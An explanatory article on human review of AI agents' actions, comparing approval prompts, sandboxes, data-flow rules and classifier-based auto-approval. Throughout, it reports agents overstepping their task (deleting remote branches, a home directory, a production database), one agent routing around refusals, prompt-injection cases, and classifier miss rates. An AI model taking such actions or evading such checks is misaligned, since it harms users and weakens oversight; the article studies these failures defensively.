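# Human review of AI agents' actions: cost, fatigue and over-reliance

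## What reviewing an agent's steps involves

In human review of AI agents' actions, a person checks what an AI agent does, or is about to do, on that person's behalf. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and buying things. A common safeguard is the approval prompt, which pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses the next action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products and found approval prompts in 15.

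In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe how such a product works. The model only produces text, including tool calls, which are structured requests to do something such as read a file or run a command. A separate program, the harness, carries out each call on the user's computer with the user's own privileges and returns the result to the model, which then issues another call. The harness also stops to ask for approval. Each action is a step, and a session may run to hundreds of steps.

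An agent's steps are real operations, so errors do more harm than they do in a chat. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a chatbot's mistake usually stays on the screen, while the same mistake by an agent can delete a file, leak a secret or cause an unintended transfer of money. They add that a single checkbox or command argument can have consequences far out of proportion to its size.

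### A short coding session

Suppose a developer is using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in its Manual mode, which asks before most edits and commands. She asks it to fix the failing login test and then "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in a software project. Developers keep branches on their own machines (local branches) and on a server the team shares (remote branches).

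The agent first reads the login code and the test. No prompt appears, because Claude Code doesn't require approval for steps that only read project files. Next the agent proposes an edit, and she looks at the changed lines and allows it. Then it asks to run the tests. Anthropic's documentation shows the prompt for this step, which has a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`), the question "Do you want to proceed?" and a list of answers. She can approve the command, approve it and turn off prompts for commands of this kind, switch to an automatic mode, or say no. She approves it, and the test passes.

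For the second request, the agent lists the remote branches, picks out those whose names fit a pattern, and proposes a `git push origin --delete` command followed by a dozen branch names. This step is based on a real case. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an entry in the company's internal incident log in which an agent with the same vague instruction selected branches in the same way and issued the delete.

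### What the person needs to know

The prompt for the deletion has the same layout as the prompt for the tests. To judge the deletion, the developer first has to know what the command does. `git push` ordinarily uploads work, but with `--delete` it removes every listed name from the remote repository, according to Git's manual. She also has to decide whether her request covered this, which only she can do, since she may have meant only the local copies on her machine. Finally, she has to find out whose branches these are and whether they hold unfinished work, because a pattern of names doesn't show either.

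Finally, she needs to know whether the team could undo a mistake, which can differ between branches in the same command. GitHub's *Deleting a branch used for a pull request* explains that users can restore a branch if it belonged to a closed pull request (a pull request is a proposal to merge one branch into another). For other branches, an answer in the GitHub forum thread *How do you restoreBranches that You Deleted from the /branches screen* explains that deletion removes only a reference to the latest saved change, so the work can survive. The recovery method it describes requires someone to still have a copy of the repository containing that work.

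Zhong and colleagues point out that approval prompts show commands rather than their effects. Their example is `cargo build`, a routine command that compiles a program. If the project depends on a malicious package, the build can read the user's private login key and change the command-line settings, but the person approving it sees only the innocuous command.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026), which describes an automatic approver for coding agents, gives a fuller list of things to check. The approver's instructions cover the goal and scope the user authorised, access to passwords and other credentials, changes to security controls, a command's immediate effects, effects it sets up for a later installation or start-up, and uncertainty in the evidence. A human approver has to check the same things, usually in a few seconds.

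In practice, people use shortcuts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They found that practitioners weigh an action's scope and risk, its fit with the task and how easily they could reverse it. Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read permission than other permissions. For deleting files, 69.2% were less willing and 23.4% said they would never agree. One interviewee recalled an agent that asked to delete the whole C drive. These are self-reports, so they are better evidence of the standards practitioners hold than of what they do after dozens of prompts in a day.

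### Why an agent may propose a harmful step

Anthropic lists four reasons, and each of them could produce the deletion command in the session above.

- Excess initiative: the agent understands the goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. It deletes the team's branches because that, too, is tidying up.
- Honest mistake: the agent misjudges what an action will affect. It takes a colleague's branch for one of its own.
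- Prompt injection: someone has hidden instructions in a file, web page or other content that the agent reads, and these turn it from the user's task to the attacker's. A comment planted in the login code might ask for the removal of a branch that contains a security fix.
- A goal of its own: the agent pursues an end that neither the user nor an attacker gave it. Anthropic wrote in the same post that it did not then see this in practice, though it tests each model for it.

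The developer would see the same line of text in all four cases, so looking for signs of hostility would not help her much. Anthropic describes excess initiative as tricky to catch because the action resembles sensible problem-solving. She would do better to check whether she authorised the step. Overreach is any action that goes beyond what the user authorised, whether or not an attacker is involved.

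Much of the publicly reported harm from agents comes from ordinary error. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 76 the model pursued the wrong goal, in 50 it exceeded the scope of the task, in 27 it used a tool incorrectly and in 21 it followed injected instructions, with some reports counted under several causes. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. Another tried to remove a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, because "~" stands for that directory on the command line. The counts don't reliably show how often each cause occurs, since people report the harm they notice, and a wiped folder is easier to notice than a stolen password.

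### Forms of review

A reviewer who approves each step, as the developer does in the session, must make a decision before every consequential action. People also review agents in other ways, often alongside step-by-step approval in the same session.

Users can approve a plan before the agent acts. In the plan mode that Anthropic's *permission modes* page describes, the agent explores the project and writes a proposal, and normally edits nothing until the user accepts it. The developer might have seen "delete old remote branches" in the plan and removed it before the agent wrote any command. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who put effort into this stage to avoid repairs later. The agent's later steps can still depart from the plan.

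Watching and interrupting means following the agent's log as it works and stopping it when something looks wrong. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that their interviewees rarely did this and mostly glanced at the log, perhaps because they handed over tasks small enough to finish quickly. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. The two findings are compatible, since a person can step in occasionally without watching steadily. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often.

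Checking the result comes last, once the agent has finished. Among the respondents to Salerno and colleagues, 52.3% do this by reading the changes or running the program. It works well for edits that a developer can reverse, but badly for actions whose effects, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes, may never appear in the resulting code. For example, a developer who carefully read the finished login fix would not learn that a dozen branches were gone from the server.

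Several settings reduce how often the agent asks a person for approval. An always-allow rule, which the user can create by answering "don't ask again", lets matching commands run without a prompt. Auto-approve is any setting that lets steps run without asking a person. Some versions remove the check entirely (developers call this "YOLO mode"), while others, such as Claude Code's auto mode, have a second model do it. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an action can reach, but it does not protect anything the agent can still reach from inside it. For example, if the sandbox lets the agent log in to the team's server, the remote branches are still exposed.

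### The four outcomes of a decision

A step is harmful or harmless, and the reviewer allows it or refuses it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer allows the step | Reviewer refuses the step |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful step | Miss: the agent deletes a colleague's unfinished work | Catch: the branches survive |
| Harmless step | The tests run and work goes on | False alarm: the tests do not run and the agent must find another way |

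The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of harmful steps. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of harmless steps. The two should be measured separately because harmful steps are usually rare. If two of 200 prompts are harmful, a person who approves everything decides correctly 99% of the time but has a miss rate of 100%. For the same reason, an approval rate, such as the 93% that Anthropic reported for Claude Code, does not show how many harmful steps got through. A person who refuses everything has a miss rate of zero, but the agent gets no work done. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) therefore measured both how much overreach people blocked and how many of the required actions the agent completed, in an experiment with a simulated agent that exceeded its instructions.

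A refusal is also less final than it looks in the table, because the agent may pursue the same aim another way. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether the new route respected the limits behind the refusals.

Every prompt takes time and mental effort (its interaction cost), because a person has to read it, decide, make any corrections and get back to other work. This is true of harmless steps too, and Wang and colleagues note that one request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts.

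Repetition also causes habituation, in which people respond less and less to a stimulus that recurs without consequence. After thirty harmless requests to run tests, the developer may approve the request to delete branches with the same keystroke.

Automation bias means following a machine's output without adequate checking, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. It does not depend on repetition, so it can occur at the first prompt. If the description on the prompt reads "Delete old branches", the developer may accept that the branches are old without looking at any of them. Anthropic removes such descriptions from what its automatic classifier reads so that the agent's account of a command cannot influence its decision, but a human reviewer sees them first.

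### Three views of what people should review

One view is that human approval is indispensable because, as Wang and colleagues argue, only the user can say what they intended. Another is that routine approval should pass to automatic limits such as classifiers, rules and sandboxes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that a classifier would replace step-by-step approval for most users, though the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A third view is that people should make fewer checks, at points where they can see more. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them together, and interrupts earlier only for sensitive access.

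The disagreement is partly about whether software can infer what a user has authorised from what the user typed. It is also about how long a check takes, whether people are still paying attention at the hundredth prompt, and whether an attentive person recognises a harmful step. Where to place a check also depends on which mistakes a person can undo afterwards.

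## The case for asking a person before each consequential action

The security argument for approval prompts has three premises. Outsiders can misdirect a model through the content it reads, no filter stops every such attempt, and some actions are irreversible. If all three hold, any action with serious consequences should first require a decision that the outsider's text does not directly control. Defenders of human approval add that a person should make this decision, because only the user knows what they wanted.

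### The security argument

A model receives the user's request and everything it fetches as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts carry the user's authority. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*, a manual page for developers building agents on Amazon's Bedrock service, warns that the agent will follow instructions contained in the data a tool returns.

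In *Toward a Human-Centered Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe building a phishing website and telling Anthropic's computer-use agent, which operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, to get a discount there. When the site requested a driver's licence number, the agent typed in the fake one it had. A newer model might well refuse, but such a request is hard to filter out because it looks like part of the task.

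The user may not be able to see the attack either. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, says in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* that injected text works as long as the model reads it, even if people cannot see it. Fine-tuning a model, or having it draw on retrieved documents, does not fully prevent prompt injection, according to OWASP. The 2026 edition of its list, quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), advises developers to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model, rather than try to build a model that nobody can fool.

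An attacker is more likely to get past an imperfect filter with repeated attempts. If a filter stops 99% of injections and an attacker plants 100, each with an independent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

It is less clear how often such attacks cause harm in practice. According to Invicti, OWASP combined a vote among practitioners with 7,714 recorded incidents to produce its 2026 list. The practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten if OWASP had used only the incident records. OWASP argues that defenders work hard on this problem, so fewer successful attacks reach the public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if the attacks were rare.

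The case for asking first holds even without an attacker. OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for a system's capacity to take damaging actions when its model malfunctions, whatever the cause. This risk rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list, and the vote and the incident record were largely consistent on it. An agent that deletes a colleague's branch after mistaking it for its own can do the same damage as one that follows a planted instruction, and a check before the deletion guards against both.

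The argument depends on actions being irreversible, so it supports approval before consequential actions but gives little reason to ask before an edit that one keystroke can revert. A user can inspect such an edit afterwards and lose little. By the time anyone inspects a payment or a message to a customer, however, the money or information is already gone.

The benefit of adding a reviewer to a filter depends on how many harmful steps the reviewer catches, which has to be measured. If the filter misses 1% of harmful steps and the reviewer misses half of those, the two together miss 0.5%. This assumes that people can recognise the steps the filter misses as easily as other harmful steps. But an instruction disguised well enough to pass the filter may also produce an action that looks ordinary to the reviewer.

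An approval prompt can also misdescribe the agent's action. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* lists this danger under the exploitation of users' trust. Approval therefore protects people only as far as the prompt accurately shows what the agent will do.

Even with these qualifications, the security argument shows only that some independent check should come before the action. That check could be a fixed rule, such as one against deleting remote branches, which text on a web page cannot override. To show that a person should do the checking, defenders of approval also need the claim about what users intend.

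### Who recommends approval, and for which actions

Official recommendations differ mainly in how many actions they cover. The broadest comes from the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. The first version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show confirmation prompts for operations, with no exception for harmless ones. The version of 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026), still recommends that a person be able to refuse.

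The wording leaves developers considerable freedom. Both versions use "SHOULD", which in technical standards marks advice that a developer may depart from for good reason, and both add that the protocol does not prescribe any particular way of involving the user. Giving users the ability to deny a tool call also does not mean that they must approve it before it runs. A product that ran every call immediately but displayed a stop button could arguably claim to offer that ability.

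MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, gives similarly general advice. *Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions*, PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, recommends that the user or another responsible person approve an agent's actions before it takes them. Auditing software may help, but a person should make the final decision.

OWASP's advice is narrower. PID:one's *OWASP LLM01:2025* reproduces its recommendations on prompt injection, which include requiring human approval for high-risk actions and restricting the model's access as tightly as possible. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* lists approval of high-impact actions alongside several other measures, most of which remove tools and permissions that the agent does not need.

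OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. Hidden instructions in an incoming message make the assistant search the mailbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could have prevented this by choosing a tool that only reads mail, by giving the assistant read-only access to the account, or by making the user review each message and press "send". The first two remedies require no attention from the user, but they are possible only because a summarising assistant never needs to send mail. If the assistant's job were to answer mail, only the user's review would remain.

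In *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google similarly advises Android developers to require human approval for all high-impact operations and to strictly limit an app's tools and permissions.

Amazon's guidance is the most detailed. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises against sending every action to a person, because reviewers then approve requests without properly checking them. As a baseline, AWS lets agents read data without asking and requires one reviewer for low-risk changes. Financial transactions, data deletion and communication with outsiders require stricter approval, which may mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. If nobody responds in time, the system should normally block the action.

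Wang and colleagues describe how OpenAI's products differ in when they ask for approval. Codex, its coding agent, runs commands inside a sandbox without asking and prompts the user when a command would cross the sandbox's boundary. ChatGPT's "actions", which connect the chatbot to other companies' services, prompt on every external call. The user can allow or deny the call but gets almost no context.

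Anyone who wants approval only for consequential actions has to decide which actions those are. AWS advises developers not to leave this decision to a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent, since an attacker could manipulate the model into labeling a dangerous action as low-risk. The final decision should follow fixed rules based on the type of action and the resource it affects. AWS also advises that each "always allow" answer cover only a specific command or resource, since blanket permission for a whole type of operation amounts to having no human oversight of it.

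### Wang, Li and Tian's five reasons

Wang and colleagues argue that people will still be needed as AI improves, because an automatic check compares each action with the user's request, and requests are imprecise. Taken literally, "read the file and follow its instructions" authorises whatever an attacker puts in the file. "Fix this bug" doesn't specify which files the agent may change or which services it may contact.

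They also argue that even a better model would sometimes lack information that only the user has. When the developer asked for a clean-up of old branches, no agent could have worked out from her words whether she meant the team's copies. Personal data raises the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues, who built the phishing site, note that one user may accept a disclosure that another would refuse, and they recommend asking for consent when the question arises.

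This is the most durable of the five reasons, but it doesn't directly support approval prompts. Wang and colleagues support it with a study of underspecified programming tasks, in which letting agents ask clarifying questions improved task success by up to 74%. A language model played the user and supplied the missing information, which is a different job from judging a command. The developer's agent could have asked "local branches only, or the team's as well?" before it began. Answering would have prevented the deletion and taken her less effort than reviewing a prompt with a dozen branch names.

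The third reason is that if a second language model judges the agent's actions, an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead the judge with the same text. Developers can restrict what the judge reads, as Anthropic does. Wang and colleagues accept that this can work for narrow, structured decisions but doubt that it works for open-ended ones. They cite evidence that models fine-tuned as judges lose accuracy sharply on material unlike their training data.

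Wang and colleagues also argue that a person's direct statement of intent is more reliable than a model's inference. In their example, software can instantly and unambiguously apply a rule that lets an agent read anything in the project folder, whereas a model asked whether reading the system's list of user accounts is "relevant" to fixing a web app has to guess. But the user writes this rule once, and software then enforces it without asking anybody. The example therefore supports letting people set limits in advance at least as strongly as it supports asking them about each step.

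Their last reason is that the industry has converged on human involvement, for which they rely on their survey.

Wang and colleagues respond to the objection that models are improving quickly. They argue that more capable models will still be missing information, and that a model guarding another model will still be vulnerable. Their argument is convincing for information that nobody has written down, but it is uncertain how much of that information there is. They cite a study in which a language model predicted users' permission decisions from context with 85.1% accuracy, which suggests that users' wishes can often be guessed. However, the model got about one decision in seven wrong, and the average does not show whether those errors were on trivial requests or dangerous ones.

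### What the survey of 21 products shows

Wang and colleagues classified the security features of 21 agent products as of April 2026, using public documentation, engineering blogs and similar material. They found limits on what the agent can reach in 16 products, approval prompts in 15, and policies written by users or developers in 14. The figure for prompts is approximate, because their product-by-product list of approval features names 13 systems and omits Amazon's Bedrock, although AWS documents user confirmation there. Even if the figure is off by two or three, most of the products can ask for approval.

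Their count of automatic intent checks is out of date. They looked for "intent anchoring", which is software that checks each action against the user's ordinary request without asking the user anything, and found it in none of the 21 products. Even in April, that result depended partly on how they defined their categories. They recorded that CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, used a language model as a judge, but they classified this as policy enforcement.

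Claude Code, another of the 21, now has such a check in its auto mode, which has been the default for most users since August 2026. One of the most experienced companies has thus chosen such a check for routine use, though not for high-stakes changes to live systems. This weakens Wang and colleagues' earlier argument that the absence of such checks was a sign that experienced companies found them inadequate.

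The wide adoption of approval prompts is also weak evidence that they work. Wang and colleagues call the deployment figures a natural experiment, but they lack the outcome data an experiment needs, such as the rates of harmful actions in products with and without prompts. Public documentation can show that a feature exists, but not how many customers leave it on or how they respond to prompts.

Companies could have converged on prompts for other reasons. A confirmation dialog is easy to build, customers expect one, and it moves some of the responsibility for a bad outcome to the person who clicked. The 21 teams could also study one another's products and read the same public guidance. Wang and colleagues give the counterexample of early security warnings in web browsers, which were widespread even though the vast majority of users ignored them. They expect agents' prompts to cause approval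 fatigue in the same way, and they describe current human involvement as broken.

In the survey's one observation about outcomes, Wang and colleagues trace every public incident they collected to products or settings that allowed all actions by default. In one of these incidents, the coding company Replit's agent deleted a production database in July 2025. This supports having some restriction, but not approval in particular, because a sandbox with no access to the production database would also have prevented the deletion. One cannot calculate how much riskier the open defaults were without knowing how many people used each kind of product.

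### Accountability and Article 14

An approval also creates a record of who decided. AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision and the times of the request and the answer. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the company can find out who agreed to the payment and what they knew. Customers and courts cannot hold a model accountable, so on this view someone they can hold accountable should make the decision.

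The argument is strongest in organisations, where the reviewer and the person who gave the agent its task may be different people. It adds little for a developer working alone, who is responsible for the agent's work whether or not she clicks "yes". Holding reviewers responsible can also be unfair. If a prompt shows only a command and the reviewer has a few seconds to read it, the log will record who approved the action but not whether that person had a reasonable chance to judge it. AWS tries to prevent this by having developers store the agent's reasoning, its sources and the likely consequences where the reviewer can consult them.

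Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Human in the loop in AI risk management*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, cites the article as an example of lawmakers adopting the human-in-the-loop idea. "High-risk" covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, as well as safety components of certain regulated products, so an ordinary coding session would not normally count.

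Article 14 requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it, but it does not generally require a person to approve each action. It requires prior confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where, with some exceptions, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. It also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on a system's output, known as automation bias.

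These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

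## The case for replacing routine approval with automatic limits

Software can provide an independent check on an agent's actions in place of a person. People who favour automatic limits argue that attention is scarce and that most requests are harmless, as Claude Code's 93% approval rate suggests. Each harmless prompt uses up attention that a dangerous one would need, whereas software enforces a limit as strictly on the five-hundredth command as on the first.

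Supporters of automatic limits also argue that constant prompts push people towards having no check at all. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users of OpenAI's Codex switch to a mode with no restrictions, and that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which can run almost anything. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off, and for users like these the realistic alternative to an automatic limit is no review.

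Like sandboxes, data-flow rules and a second model can take over routine approval. The rules restrict what an agent can do with information from particular sources, and the second model evaluates each action in the person's place.

### Sandboxes

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes supervising what an agent does from limiting what it can do. A sandbox limits what the agent can do, so it works the same way whether the agent has made a mistake or is following an attacker's instructions.

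Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox in Claude Code. The operating system lets the agent's commands change files in the project folder but not outside it. Network traffic must pass through a separate program, which connects only to approved addresses and prompts the user about new ones. The same limits apply to any program a command starts, so a malicious package run by `cargo build` could not change the user's command-line settings or send a stolen login key to an unapproved address.

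The file limits and the network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, an agent could send out any secret it managed to read. Without file limits, it could tamper with the system around it and regain access to the network.

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. This figure does not measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

Sandboxes are especially useful when the user could not judge an approval prompt. Anthropic does not expect users of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, to understand shell commands, so Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user chooses to share. The user's stored passwords and keys remain outside the virtual machine.

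A sandbox can still fail if it allows too much. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its sandbox allowed that traffic. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic fixed this by also checking whose account each request uses. It concluded that approving an address means approving everything a program can do there.

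Sandboxes also don't protect the systems the agent needs to reach for its task, such as the team's server in the coding session. In the web version of Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox holds the login details and checks, among other things, that the agent pushes only to the branch set for the task. This narrower limit would probably have stopped the deletion, but somebody has to know in advance which branch the task concerns.

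### Rules about where data came from and where it may go

Data-flow rules, known in computer science as information-flow control, address prompt injection without trying to recognise it. As Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, software labels every piece of data an agent handles. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it.

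When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions on every input. If *z* derives from *x* and *y*, its label is ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), where ⊔ combines the restrictions of both labels. Combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. If Alice and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

Before each tool call, the software checks these labels against a policy. The policy may allow a consequential action only if nothing untrusted has influenced the agent's decision to take it, and may let the agent send data only if every recipient has permission to read it. If a call fails the check, the software blocks it or refers it to a person.

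Once the email assistant in OWASP's example has read a stranger's message, the software treats the assistant's later decisions as untrusted and refuses to forward the user's private mail to the stranger, whether or not the message looks suspicious. Kolluri and colleagues describe this protection as provable, provided that the labels and policies are correct and that the user, the tools and the planning model are trustworthy.

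The rules also block harmless work, because many legitimate tasks depend on untrusted content. The FIDES system reduces this problem by hiding untrusted content from the main model. The model can pass a hidden email to another tool, or have a separate, isolated model extract a date from it, without reading the email. This works for filing a message, but not for a request such as "do what this email asks".

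Restrictive labels also accumulate during a task, a problem known as label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied it in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* by simulating groups of agents that share tasks of 20 tool calls, without running any language models. They measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or came after the agent had been exposed to it.

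Label creep was worse when agents passed information through intermediaries. When each task included four sensitive calls, routing everything through a central agent raised the affected share by about five percentage points compared with an ideal arrangement where agents that needed to communicate did so directly. Labels still spread even in the ideal arrangement. Gregory and colleagues conclude that good design alone cannot solve the problem, and that systems need a safe way to remove labels.

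*APPA* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. The agent opens untrusted data in a separate branch of the session. That branch can return information to the main branch only in a restricted format. The main branch can then continue without inheriting the untrusted label.

### Measuring how rarely a defence needs a person

Data-flow rules have reduced the share of tasks an agent completes in ordinary benchmarks by up to 30%. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair because the benchmarks let an undefended agent take every action freely, while a real product would keep stopping to ask for approval. They propose measuring a defence by the autonomy it allows, meaning the share of consequential actions an agent can safely carry out without a person's approval.

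One of two related measures used in practice is v(τ), the number of tool calls in a run τ that the policy cannot clear. Each of these calls would need a person to review it.

- Human-in-the-loop load is the sum of v(τ) over all the tasks the agent completes.
- TCR@k, the task completion rate with at most *k* approvals, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v(τ) ≤ k.

Suppose an agent completes three tasks, which need zero, one and four approvals. Its load is 5, its TCR@0 is one third and its TCR@1 is two thirds.

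Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. The results below are averages over five runs with OpenAI's o3-mini, a model well behind today's best.

| Agent | Approvals needed on completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a data-flow check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
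| FIDES, which also hides untrusted content | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, which also plans around the rules | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia tells the model which rules apply, so that the model can avoid reading untrusted content unnecessarily. When its designers tested it with o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

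Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But the software then treats everything in the email as trusted, so it could act on a malicious item the user overlooked.

On a second benchmark, WASP, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The attacks diverted the undefended agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. But the tasks consisted of posting a comment or upvoting a post, which an agent can do without reading any text an attacker wrote. AgentDojo is the more informative test because many of its tasks require the agent to read such text.

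In these experiments, Kolluri and colleagues counted approval requests but did not have people answer them. They assumed that a user would approve the legitimate requests and stop the attacks. Their measures therefore show how much work a defence leaves for people, but not how well people would do it.

### Auto mode in outline

Fixed rules cannot express everything a user might want to forbid. A permission rule can match a command or a file path, for example, but it cannot enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what the file contains. Developers often write instructions for Claude Code in a project file called CLAUDE.md. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines how many of the security instructions in these files a built-in control could enforce. An automatic count put the share at 16.6%, but a sample labelled by people supported a much lower figure.

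A model can judge meaning, but it sometimes judges wrongly. Anthropic introduced auto mode, which uses a model this way, on 24 March 2026. That day, Willison (2026) described it in *Auto mode for Claude Code* as an alternative to skipping permissions altogether. By November, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan.

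Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out how the software handles each action.

1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every `python` command.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without review, with exceptions for protected files such as Claude Code's own settings.
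3. It sends everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, to the classifier model.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user starts receiving prompts again.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews the same evidence, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic says auto mode would block the deletion of the remote branches because the request was vague and the action was destructive.

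Users can also state limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block matching actions. However, the software may drop the message that contained the limit when it condenses a long conversation. For a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule that forbids the action.

### How often auto mode errs

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The counts below follow from its published percentages.

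| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Needless blocks | 850 (8.5%) | 40 (0.4%) |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Misses | about 3 (6.6%) | about 9 (17%) |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 18 (1.8%) | 57 (5.7%) |

The second stage removed 810 of the 850 needless blocks, but it also let through more harmful actions. At these rates, if only one action in 1,000 were harmful, about five in six blocks would still be needless. This is why Anthropic has the agent look for another route after a block instead of ending the session.

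The miss rate for overreach is a rough estimate because it is based on 52 cases. If they were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 9% to 30%. But Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier may do better or worse on those cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who told the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. This fits Wang and colleagues' objection that a model judge has to infer intentions the user never wrote down. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

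In a later, larger test, reported in August 2026, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while paid testers who saw the same commands in permission prompts refused 143 (14%). The classifier's block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer, which supports the claim that software does not tire. But the commands were clearly dangerous, so the test does not show how well the classifier handles cases where the right decision depends on what the user authorised.

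Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested the classifier for Anthropic, using synthetic attacks designed to find its weaknesses. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate on ordinary work, because Apollo designed these attacks to succeed.

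Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work, and the percentages describe only flagged sessions.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

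Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox to a separate agent instead of the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have gone to the user under manual approval, but the reviewing agent approved 713 of them. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

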